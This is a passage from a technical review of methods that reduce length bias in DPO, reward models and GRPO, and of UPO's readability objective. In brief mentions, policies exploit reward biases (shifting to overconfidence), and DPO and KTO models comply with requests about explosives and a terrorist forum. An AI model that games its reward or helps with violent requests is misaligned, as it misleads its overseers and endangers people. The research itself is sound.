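LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's here, and 6% to 24% shorter on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, so the paper's headline figure of 10% to 40% is slightly high. LD-DPO also scored higher than DPO on both benchmarks for all six models, although some of the MT-Bench differences were under 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

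The comparison uses the same models, data and judge for every method, but probably not equal tuning. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\delta$ and found a different optimum for each model, but list only one setting for each rival method. They ran R-DPO, Park and colleagues' method, with $\alpha = 0.05$, five times the value in Park and colleagues' first HH test. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, this setting lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.007, so training practically ignores the pair. That may explain why R-DPO shortened answers about as much as LD-DPO but scored below DPO on MT-Bench for five of the six models.

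SimPO did worse in Liu and colleagues' runs than in its original paper, where Meng et al. report gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 without a substantial increase in length. Liu and colleagues found that SimPO's answers were 2% to 17% shorter than DPO's, but its win rate was higher for only three of the six models.

Long rejected answers seem to matter as much as long chosen ones in making DPO-trained models verbose. In an ablation on the Llama 3 chat model, discounting extra tokens only in chosen answers reduced the average length on AlpacaEval 2 by 41 tokens. Discounting them only in rejected answers reduced it by 42, and doing both reduced it by 85. This raises doubts about Liu and colleagues' explanation that DPO causes verbosity mainly by making long chosen answers more probable.

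### Correcting the reward model

A corrected reward model can score a policy's answers during RLHF or label new pairs for DPO. In *ODIN*, Chen et al. (2024) built a reward model with two heads, which are final layers that each turn the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. They trained the heads together on the usual preference pairs, while pushing one head's scores to correlate with length and the other's not to. The length head captures the part of the raters' preference that length can predict. Chen et al. discarded this head before reinforcement learning, so the policy received only the other head's quality score. They report that this eliminated the reward's correlation with length and significantly improved the policy.

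ODIN needs no extra labels, but it does require training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead corrected the scores of existing ones. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true quality score and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bias, they collect many scored answers and fit a smooth curve $\hat r(|y|)$ to the average reward at each length. Subtracting the curve gives a calibrated difference between two answers:

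$$\hat\Delta = \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

Suppose answers of about 1,500 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of about 900 characters score 1.4. If a long answer scores 2.3 and a short one scores 1.9, the long answer leads by 0.4. But the difference in length alone predicts a lead of 0.6, so after calibration the short answer wins by 0.2.

This correction is fair only if answers of any two lengths have the same true quality on average, an assumption Huang and colleagues state explicitly. If longer answers in the collection are more complete, calibration removes reward they deserve. ODIN has a similar weakness, because its quality head must not correlate with length even where true quality does.

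Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The average size of the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining calibration with a fixed length penalty raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point. Calibration reversed more preferences in models with a stronger length bias. Using the same procedure to correct for formatting, measured by the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, raised accuracy by nearly two points.

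The fixed penalty alone subtracted 0.001 points per character and left the average correlation at 0.21. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty may outweigh every other difference for one model and hardly affect another. Huang and colleagues also tested how much win rates changed when they instructed the same language models to be detailed or concise. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7b as judge, this sensitivity was 37.8% under the fixed penalty and 11.8% after calibration.

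Huang and colleagues tested the method in training with existing answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with five answers per prompt from each model. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a pair for DPO. Compared with uncorrected rewards, calibrated rewards raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, and the researchers report that length held steady. The fixed penalty also produced clear gains, so a simple correction provides much of the benefit.

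Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct for length while training the reward model. They train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model to the relationship between its scores and response length, and then build that relationship into the reward model to separate length from quality. They criticise earlier methods for assuming that reward rises linearly with length. This criticism applies to a fixed penalty, but much less to Huang and colleagues' curve, which can be nonlinear.

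### Penalties in reinforcement learning

When a program can check whether an answer is correct, the simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each token:

$$R(x,y) = c(y) - \lambda|y|$$

Here $c(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025), a large $\lambda$ can make a policy collapse into short, wrong answers, while a small $\lambda$ may hardly shorten answers at all. The table gives the rewards for the four answers from the earlier GRPO example, with the penalty applied either to all answers or only to correct ones.

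| Answer | All, $\lambda = 0.0002$ | All, $\lambda = 0.002$ | Correct only, $\lambda = 0.0002$ | Correct only, $\lambda = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.20 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.002$, the long correct answer gets a lower reward than the short wrong one, even if the penalty applies only to correct answers. So developers also need to limit the size of the penalty.

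If wrong answers carry the length penalty, a prompt with no correct answers teaches the policy only to write less, even when $\lambda$ is small. Restricting the penalty to correct answers solves this problem. Suppose all four answers to a hard prompt are wrong, with lengths of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. With the penalty, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small $\lambda$ is. Without the penalty, all four rewards are 0 and the prompt has no effect.

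*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested giving a length reward only to correct answers, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This produced higher accuracy and shorter outputs than giving the reward to all answers. The paper attributes the difference to conflicting signals, because short wrong answers and long correct ones earned similar rewards when all answers received the length reward.

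Another option is discounting, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor slightly below 1 for each token. A wrong answer earns no extra reward for being short. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favors discounting over a per-token penalty, which can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem. But discounting can leave almost no reward for long solutions. With a factor of 0.999, a correct answer earns 0.90 at 100 tokens, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.007 at 5,000.

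Most chat prompts have no correct answer that a program can check, so a penalty has to apply to every answer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a Skywork reward model and subtracting 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Even the smaller penalty is heavy. To break even, an answer 100 tokens longer would have to score 4 points higher, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to raters preferring it 98% of the time. The answers became shorter, but the trained model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

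### Penalising only correct answers

The developers of Kimi, a Chinese family of language models, used a length reward that compares answers to the same prompt. It has a fixed range, so it avoids the problem of choosing a price per token:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{l_i - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Here $l_i$ is an answer's length, and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer receives $\lambda_i$, which falls from 0.5 for the shortest length to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives $\lambda_i$ only if $\lambda_i$ is negative, so it can't gain reward for being short.

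*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that this reward made training unstable when it was applied from the start. Answers quickly became very short, and the policy stopped exploring different ways to solve problems. The paper's method, Short-RL, gives wrong answers no length reward and calculates $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ from correct answers alone. It treats correct answers within a set distance of the shortest one as equally good. It also switches the length reward off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls too far below its best level so far.

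Their logic experiments used a distance of 200 tokens and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 0.05. If three correct answers have 500, 650 and 1,500 tokens, their length rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness gives the longest answer a total of 0.5, which is still more than any wrong answer gets.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in four open training pipelines. Logic-RL trains Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, and the other three train models on maths problems. The table gives accuracy after training, in percent, with average length in tokens in brackets. Efficient scales the reward for correct answers by their length, and ThinkPrune penalises correct answers that exceed a length limit.

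| Method | Logic-RL | DeepScaleR | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL-Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79 (2,632) | 47.2 (3,072) | 43.0 (840) | 42.2 (791) |
| Kimi reward, later stage | 82 (763) | 46.8 (1,678) | 43.3 (621) | 42.8 (601) |
| Efficient | 68 (843) | 35.5 (1,537) | 37.8 (655) | 32.2 (532) |
| ThinkPrune | 76 (793) | 45.8 (1,621) | 40.6 (682) | 39.1 (598) |
| Short-RL | 93 (535) | 48.0 (1,700) | 42.9 (670) | 43.9 (620) |

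On the logic puzzles, Short-RL made answers 80% shorter and raised accuracy by 14 points. On maths, it made them 20% to 45% shorter with little change in accuracy. The small accuracy gains on maths are not reliable. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so solving one more of them adds 0.67 points to the average, which is most of the 0.8-point gain on DeepScaleR.

Restricting the penalty to correct answers was evidently not enough, since Efficient and ThinkPrune also do this and lost accuracy in all four pipelines. Timing seems to matter at least as much. The Kimi reward also penalises long wrong answers, yet it did little harm when Yuan and colleagues added it after ordinary training. On maths, it produced answers of about the same length and accuracy as Short-RL, but Short-RL needed less compute for training because its answers were already shorter during the main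 run. On DeepScaleR, answers averaged 1,692 tokens over the whole of training with Short-RL, against 2,523 without it.

These lengths include the reasoning, so they don't show whether the visible answers became shorter. Yuan and colleagues also limit their claims to tasks with checkable answers. There may be no shortest correct answer to compare with in a conversation or a story.

### Adjusting for difficulty

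The effect of a length penalty in GRPO depends on how many answers in the group are correct. Among the four answers in the table, with $\lambda = 0.0002$ and the penalty on correct answers only, the long correct answer has an advantage of +0.79, so training makes it more probable. If all four answers were correct, two of each length, the long ones would have an advantage of −1, and training would make them less probable even though they are correct. Adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often reduces performance. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes this loss to wrong answers diluting the baseline for length and to the penalty not matching the difficulty of the problem.

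DRPO, one of the methods in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), gives shorter correct answers more weight but compares correct answers only with one another, so every correct answer still becomes more probable.

Other methods push for shorter outputs more strongly on some questions than on others. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu et al., 2026) presents LASER-D, which adapts its length reward to the question's difficulty and the stage of training. The researchers tested it on five open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their leading example, it cut token use by 64% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5.3 points.

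*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes further and rewards longer answers to some questions. It checks whether short or long reasoning is more accurate on each question. If short reasoning is more accurate, it subtracts the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, from the reward. If long reasoning is more accurate, it adds that fraction instead. A correct answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one, but the difference can be close to zero. For example, where short reasoning works better, a correct answer at 95% of the maximum length gets a reward of 0.05, while a wrong answer at 2% gets −0.02.

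### Removing GRPO's division by length

Developers can also remove the division by answer length from GRPO's objective, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did in the experiment where wrong answers stopped getting longer and reasoning performance held up. This change doesn't reward brevity, so it can't by itself encourage short wrong answers. It also can't correct a reward that favours length, and could even make answers longer where a reward model scores long chat answers higher.

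### Comparisons between studies and open recipes

The gains from different studies aren't comparable. Huang and colleagues' calibrated rewards improved the win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct by about 9.5 points over uncorrected rewards, and Liu and colleagues' LD-DPO improved it by 3.8 points over standard DPO. Both experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and AlpacaEval 2, but Huang and colleagues trained on answers that Llama had written and a reward model had ranked, while Liu and colleagues used the dataset's own pairs. Neither study tested the other's method.

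In reinforcement learning studies, the maximum output length set during training can also shorten answers. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that models trained with a short limit may learn to produce short outputs even without a length reward. A fair test therefore needs a control run with the same limit and no length penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* nearly meets this standard. It trains the same three small models with each method on the same maths data, and sets a limit of 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of answers exceeded at the start of training.

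Even a well-controlled comparison may miss a bias that has moved from length to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing bias corrections on answers from the optimised policy, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length.

Open training recipes from 2025 tend to penalize length cautiously, judging by the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). DAPO penalizes only answers that pass a set length and increases the penalty gradually, partly to reduce noise in the reward from answers that the length limit cuts off. Light-R1 rewards shorter correct answers but caps the reward to prevent length from collapsing early in training. Yuan and colleagues note that Kimi's developers applied their length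 reward only after the main reinforcement learning stage.

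## Training on reading level as a second objective

A developer who wants easier answers can add a readability score to the training objective, just as others subtract a length penalty. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) proposed a way to do this without generating new answers during training. The final version, published in 2025, renamed the method Unified Preference Optimization (UPO). Models trained with UPO wrote answers more than one and a half grade levels easier than those from models trained with KTO, but hardly easier than those from the SFT models they started from.

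### Why a readability formula has no gradient

An optimiser improves a model by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective. A readability formula scores a finished text from its counts of words, sentences and syllables. A tiny change in the weights shifts the probability of each word but doesn't alter a text the model has already written, so the score stays the same. It changes only in jumps, when the model picks a different word. Badrinath and colleagues used Textstat's consensus grade, which also rounds the results of several formulas and takes the most common grade, so its jumps can be larger.

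Reinforcement learning doesn't need to differentiate the score. The average reward of the policy's answers changes smoothly with the weights, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side needs only each answer's score and the gradient of its log-probability, which the model can supply. But it averages over the current policy's own answers, so the policy must generate new answers throughout training. Badrinath and colleagues estimated that 15,000 training steps would take 26 days for Llama 13B on eight A100 processors, at about 2.5 minutes per batch of 32 answers. A UPO run on the same model took about one day.

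Training on existing answers (offline training) takes less compute, but the policy didn't generate those answers. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each answer's influence by its probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Over hundreds of tokens, this ratio can become enormous or almost zero. Badrinath and colleagues tried A-LOL and a version of PPO, two offline methods that use such ratios, and the training loss occasionally exploded.

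Another option is to collect preference labels for reading level. The practical objection is the cost of collecting them. The first version of the paper uses a result from sorting theory to argue against this option. Ranking $n$ answers by comparing them two at a time can take on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons, and a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, whereas a one-line formula can rank them all. This argument applies only to an exact ranking, and a reward model can learn to recognise simple text from far fewer labels.

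### MODPO's use of the second reward

DPO can take in a second reward without reinforcement learning, in the same way as it takes in Park and colleagues' length penalty. Let $R$ be the developer's auxiliary reward, with weight $\alpha$. Adding $\alpha R(x,y)$ to the raters' reward, where they subtracted $\alpha|y|$, gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m - \alpha\,\Delta R\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta R = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)$$

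where $m$ is DPO's usual margin. Readers who work from the appendix of the UPO paper should check the signs, because it labels the probability that the second answer wins as the probability that the first one does. The slip doesn't affect UPO's results, since UPO doesn't train on this loss.

MODPO (multi-objective DPO) does train on a loss of this form. Its gradient shows what Badrinath and colleagues object to:

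$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta R - m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The auxiliary reward changes the size of each update but not its direction. Suppose a rater chose the technical answer about ears, with a readability reward of 0, over a plain answer with a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38, so the policy still learns to write the technical answer, but more slowly.

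Raters often chose the harder answer: in 54.1% of the training pairs, the chosen answer was less readable than the rejected one. Badrinath and colleagues take this as a reason to give readability its own term in the loss. But the figure is close to half, so raters chose the easier answer in many pairs, and MODPO gives those pairs more weight. MODPO's loss also has the right optimum in theory, because if many raters labelled every pair, their conflicting choices would balance exactly where the policy maximises the combined objective. With one label per pair and a single pass through the data, training may end far from that point.

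In the experiments, MODPO barely affected reading level. On Llama 13B, its answers had an average readability reward of 0.29, the same as DPO's. In the first version of the paper, the MODPO model wrote only German and won none of its comparisons, while in the final version it had a win rate of 38.8%. This change suggests that the result depends heavily on the setup. Badrinath and colleagues suspect that the strong results reported by MODPO's developers depended on reward models trained with expert labels for the same dataset, whereas their own rewards came from a formula and a general-purpose classifier.

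They also tried writing each answer's reward into the prompt during DPO training and then requesting the maximum reward at test time. The average readability reward was 0.28, so this didn't work either.

### UPO's two-part loss

UPO leaves the raters' preferences to KTO and adds a separate term for the auxiliary reward. The added term pulls the policy towards the distribution that would be best if only the auxiliary reward counted:

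$$\pi_R^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_R(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha A(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

Here $V(x)$ is a small network's estimate of the auxiliary reward that answers to prompt $x$ usually get. The advantage $A$ is positive if an answer's reward is higher than this estimate. Answers to a question about tax law tend to be difficult to read, so a moderately difficult answer can still have a positive advantage. Subtracting $V(x)$ doesn't change $\pi_R^*$, because it changes the reward of every answer to the prompt by the same amount.

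To move the policy towards $\pi_R^*$, UPO reduces the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_R^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Only the part containing $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the policy:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_R^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{1}{Z_R(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Two approximations make this cheap to compute. UPO drops $Z_R(x)$, and it uses the answers in the preference dataset in place of samples from the reference model. With the KTO objective written as a loss, the result is

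$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The second term is ordinary SFT with a weight on each answer, rejected as well as chosen. Each weight is an exponential, which is never negative, so the term makes every answer more probable to some extent.

Badrinath and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha/\beta = 5$. Suppose readability is the only auxiliary reward, and a prompt has one answer with a readability reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. If $V(x) = 0.5$, the first answer gets a weight of $e^{2.5} = 12.2$ and the second gets $e^{-2.5} = 0.08$, so the model mostly learns to imitate the easier-to-read answer.

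The method adds about ten lines of code to KTO. For Llama 13B, the extra computation takes 0.00015 seconds per example, compared with 0.28 seconds for the offline version of PPO.

Unlike the derivation, the code divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the likelihood term gives a long answer no more total influence than a short one. The paper's proof that training reaches the best policy for the combined objective also doesn't cover the method as tested, so the case for UPO depends on its experiments. The proof uses the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_R^*)$, which Badrinath and colleagues didn't try because it would require sampling from the policy or importance sampling.

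### The reward for reading level

For an answer with consensus grade $g$, the readability reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{read}} = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{9 - g}{5},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

The reward is 1 at grade 4 and below, falls by 0.2 per grade, and reaches 0 at grade 9. Badrinath and colleagues had a tutoring chatbot in mind and describe the target as a reading level between grades 4 and 9, but the reward falls steadily across that range. An answer at grade 8 earns only 0.2, although it would suit a 14-year-old, while an answer written for a six-year-old earns the full reward.

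Because the reward is flat at both ends, one set of answers can have a higher average reward than another without having a lower average grade. The table compares three pairs of answers.

| Grades of the two answers | Mean grade | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 14 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 9 and 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 0.2 |

The first pair earns the most reward, although one of its answers is at grade 14, which is college level. Lowering that answer to grade 10 would help readers but earn nothing. A policy can therefore do well by making some answers very simple and leaving the others as difficult as before. The mean grade has the opposite weakness, because a single rambling answer without full stops can raise it a lot. The share of answers above grade 9 avoids both problems, but it ignores how far above the limit those answers are.

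In the main experiments, Badrinath and colleagues gave readability a weight of 0.05 and safety a weight of 0.95. They measured safety with the classifier toxic-bert, which estimated the probability that an answer was toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. They chose the weights without tuning them and favored safety because they considered toxicity more important to prevent.

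UPO's default settings only slightly favour the easier to read of two equally safe answers. Lowering an answer's reading level from grade 14 to grade 4 raises $R$ by 0.05, which multiplies the answer's weight in the likelihood term by $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28. Raising the safety reward from its lowest possible value to its highest multiplies that weight by $e^{4.75}$, or about 116.

### Results on five models

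Badrinath and colleagues tested Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the original Llama 7B and 13B. They trained on a mixture of Anthropic's HH dialogues, OpenAssistant conversations and SHP, a collection of Reddit questions and replies, with one pass through the data for each UPO model. For SFT, DPO and KTO, they used models that Ethayarajh and colleagues had already trained.

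Every model then answered 512 test prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with the dataset's chosen answer and picked the one that was safer and more helpful without being "unnecessarily long/complex". The table gives averages over the five models. Toxicity is the percentage of comparisons in which toxic-bert rated the model's answer as less safe than the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Mean grade | Toxicity (%) |
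|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29.4 | 7.60 | 2.72 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 8.68 | 3.52 |
| KTO | 20.2 | 9.09 | 3.34 |
| UPO | 32.3 | 7.46 | 2.21 |

DPO raised the average grade by about 1.1 and KTO by about 1.5. UPO includes KTO's loss but had a lower grade, a higher win rate and less toxicity than KTO alone. All four win rates were below 50% because GPT-4 usually preferred the answer already in the dataset.

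UPO's win rate is 2.9 points higher than SFT's. If all 2,560 comparisons per method were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 40. But the five models answered the same kinds of prompts, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker. The win rate is also not evidence that easier answers are equally helpful, because the judge's instructions penalise complexity.

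UPO's clearest advantage over SFT is in toxicity. On the 10% of prompts most likely to provoke toxic answers, Llama 13B had a toxicity score of 50.2 after DPO, 46.8 after MODPO and 23.8 after UPO. The researchers measured safety with the same classifier that supplied the reward. They defend this as a direct test of whether training had optimised its objective, but it doesn't test whether people would consider the answers safer.

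Some of the sample answers raise doubts about that. When a user asked how to break a Ferris wheel so that everyone would fall off, the KTO model suggested explosives and a large-calibre gun, while the UPO model replied, "Is this a joke?" The UPO reply is obviously better, but it also scores −2.2 on Flesch-Kincaid and contains nothing offensive, so it would probably receive close to the maximum reward for both objectives. It would receive the same reward as an answer to a harmless question.

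### The grade without a readability reward

UPO's average grade of 7.46 is within the margin of error of SFT's 7.60. SFT models had no readability reward, so UPO's advantage over KTO may come mainly from the added likelihood term, which keeps the policy closer to the writing in the dataset.

At the start of training, the likelihood term is weaker than the KTO term. KTO's gradient has a coefficient of 0.025 on the log-probability of each token, positive for desirable answers and negative for undesirable ones. In a 100-token answer, the likelihood term adds about 0.005 per token. But KTO's updates partly cancel on habits that desirable and undesirable answers share, such as ordinary sentence length or stopping when the answer is finished, while the likelihood term reinforces these habits in both kinds of answer.

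An ablation in the appendix partly tests this explanation by replacing the auxiliary reward for Llama 13B with a random number between 0 and 1. The win rate was 47.4%, compared with about 45% for UPO with real rewards and 41.8% for KTO, all with margins of error of more than four points. Badrinath and colleagues point out that the likelihood term with a random reward amounts to noisy SFT on both chosen and rejected answers. Since a random reward did as well as a real one, the safety and readability rewards can't explain any improvement in win rate.

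They didn't report the reading grade in this test, although it would have been more informative than the win rate. If the random-reward model also averaged about grade 7.5, then the readability reward had almost no effect at its default weight. A constant reward would be a better control than a random one because it would also remove the noise.

The first version of the paper offers some indirect evidence. It reports the share of answers above grade 9, which is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean. The next table averages these shares, and the win rates from the same version, over the two Llama models and the three Pythia models. CSFT (conditional SFT) trains the model on answers marked as good or bad, then prompts it for a good one. Offline PPO uses one fixed reward for chosen answers and another for rejected ones. Neither method uses a readability reward.

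| Method | Above grade 9, Llama (%) | Above grade 9, Pythia (%) | Win rate, Llama (%) | Win rate, Pythia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 24.8 | 39.9 | 22.1 |
| CSFT | 23.8 | 23.2 | 41.2 | 22.2 |
| Offline PPO | 32.3 | 26.8 | 44.4 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 32.8 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 12.3 |
| KTO | 36.6 | 33.5 | 39.7 | 7.4 |
| UPO, first version | 25.6 | 25.8 | 43.0 | 24.1 |

CSFT had the smallest share of difficult answers in both families. UPO had about the same share as SFT, so at this weight the readability reward appears only to have offset the increase that KTO causes.

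One of the paper's sample answers also illustrates this point. A mechanical engineer asks for career advice, and Badrinath and colleagues judge UPO's reply the best of the five they compare. The reply contains an 86-word sentence, and that length alone would add 33.5 grades to the sentence's Flesch-Kincaid score.

### Giving readability more weight

UPO can lower the reading grade further if readability gets more weight. In a separate run on Llama 13B, Badrinath and colleagues used readability as the only auxiliary reward. The average grade was 6.98 (margin of error 0.36), compared with 9.23 for KTO. The number of answers above grade 9 fell by 40%, and the average readability reward roughly doubled. The win rate was 47.1%, compared with KTO's 41.8%, so this judge's ratings showed no sign of a loss in quality.

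With all the weight on readability, a grade-4 answer counts about 148 times as much as a grade-14 answer in the likelihood term, compared with 1.28 times in the main experiments. The resulting reading grade is only about 0.6 below the SFT average for the five models. In the first version of the paper, the same experiment produced an average grade of 7.6, which is no lower than the SFT average. The size of UPO's improvement over SFT is therefore uncertain, even when readability is the only auxiliary goal.

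Better evidence comes from a series of Llama 13B runs with different weights for readability and safety. Among the UPO models, the correlation between the readability weight and the readability reward was 0.75. It was −0.24 for offline PPO with the auxiliary rewards added and 0.00 for DRO-V, another offline method. Of the three methods, only UPO let the developer control reading level by changing the weight. All the UPO runs included the likelihood term, so its general effect can't explain why answers became easier to read as the readability weight rose.

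For safety, the correlation was 0.48 for UPO and 0.53 for offline PPO. On Llama 13B at the default weights, offline PPO with the auxiliary rewards also came close to UPO, with a readability reward of 0.47 compared with 0.51 and nearly the same win rate. UPO's main advantage there is that it trains faster and more stably.

Badrinath and colleagues used the same kind of experiment to draw Pareto fronts. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The front therefore shows how much of one objective a developer must give up to gain more of another. For one set of fronts, they added a third reward for short answers:

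$$r_{\mathrm{short}} = \max\!\left(\frac{T - |y|}{T},\,0\right)$$

where $T$ is the maximum length the model can handle. An empty answer would earn the full reward of 1, as it would on YapBench. To evaluate conciseness, they counted how often an answer was concise relative to the dataset's chosen answer.

UPO's front was better than DRO-V's for every pair of objectives. The volume under the three-dimensional front, a common summary measure, was 0.254 for UPO and 0.174 for DRO-V. With UPO, models that wrote more readable answers also tended to write shorter ones. This suits a developer who wants both, but it makes it hard to tell whether the readability reward produced clearer explanations or only shorter answers with less content.

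### Answer length as a confounder

Length also complicates the comparison with DPO and KTO. On Pythia 6.9B, the median answer from each method was more than five times as long as the dataset's chosen answer, and about half of their answers were between five and 100 times as long. SFT and UPO answers were about as long as the chosen ones. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the extra length of the DPO and KTO answers to rambling and invented content. DPO's general tendency to lengthen answers can't account for differences this large.

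In some Llama 13B samples, the DPO and KTO models answered a user's request for help finding a terrorist forum, then wrote the user's next messages and replied to them. In the KTO model's output, the invented user asked for the links by email. A readability formula scores the whole invented conversation, and a judge told to penalise unnecessary length will almost certainly reject it.

This explains most of UPO's advantage in win rate. In the first version's results, UPO beat KTO by 16.7 points on the Pythia models but by only 3.3 on the Llama models. A developer whose KTO model already ends its outputs in the right place should expect a gain closer to 3.3 points.

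The rise in reading grade is harder to explain by rambling on Pythia. KTO raised the share of answers above grade 9 by 10.4 points on the Llama models and 8.7 on the Pythia models, and DPO raised it by 6.6 and 4.9. If rambling on Pythia were the main cause, the increase should have been mostly on the Pythia models. Length may still have contributed, since DPO answers on Llama 13B averaged more than three times the length of the chosen ones. Comparing only answers of similar length would help separate the two effects.

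Extreme scores probably inflated KTO's mean grade as well. In the first version's readability experiment, KTO's grades had a spread of 7.1 around the mean, compared with 4.1 for UPO. A few answers with very long sentences could produce such a spread.

The preference data could also have raised the grade level directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.1% preference for harder text corresponds to a reward difference of 0.16. With $\beta = 0.1$, this difference would multiply the odds of the harder answer by about five at the optimum. But raters may have chosen the harder answers for their content or length, so the figure doesn't show that they liked difficult writing.

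The methods' ranking depends heavily on the judge's instructions. When Badrinath and colleagues used AlpacaEval instead, DPO's win rate on Llama 13B rose from 36.1% to 58.1%. A version of UPO that used DPO in place of KTO rose only from 45.1% to 48.9%, so it went from nine points ahead of DPO to nine points behind. Across the Llama 13B models they tested, average answer length and AlpacaEval win rate had a correlation of 0.90. The claim that UPO improves reading level without reducing quality therefore holds only when the judge is told to value concision.

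### Newer models and other readability rewards

Badrinath and colleagues chose Pythia and the original Llama, both from 2023, because newer models such as Llama 3 had already been trained for safety, which would make a safety reward partly redundant. That reasoning doesn't apply to reading level, since there is no obvious reason for safety training to make answers simpler. Badrinath and colleagues also report that Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't find the same rambling with Llama 3. KTO might therefore be a stronger competitor with a newer starting model, and UPO's likelihood term would have less to correct.

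Later studies have used readability as a reward in other ways, without testing UPO. *RephQA* (2025) applies GRPO to answers about public health. Its reward combines the Flesch-Kincaid grade with the share of professional terms, and is highest for answers near grade 6 with few such terms. Unlike UPO's reward, it doesn't encourage answers far below the target grade. Penalising professional terms also makes it harder to earn the reward just by splitting sentences. One variant uses the positions of those terms to divide the reward among an answer's tokens, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token the same advantage.

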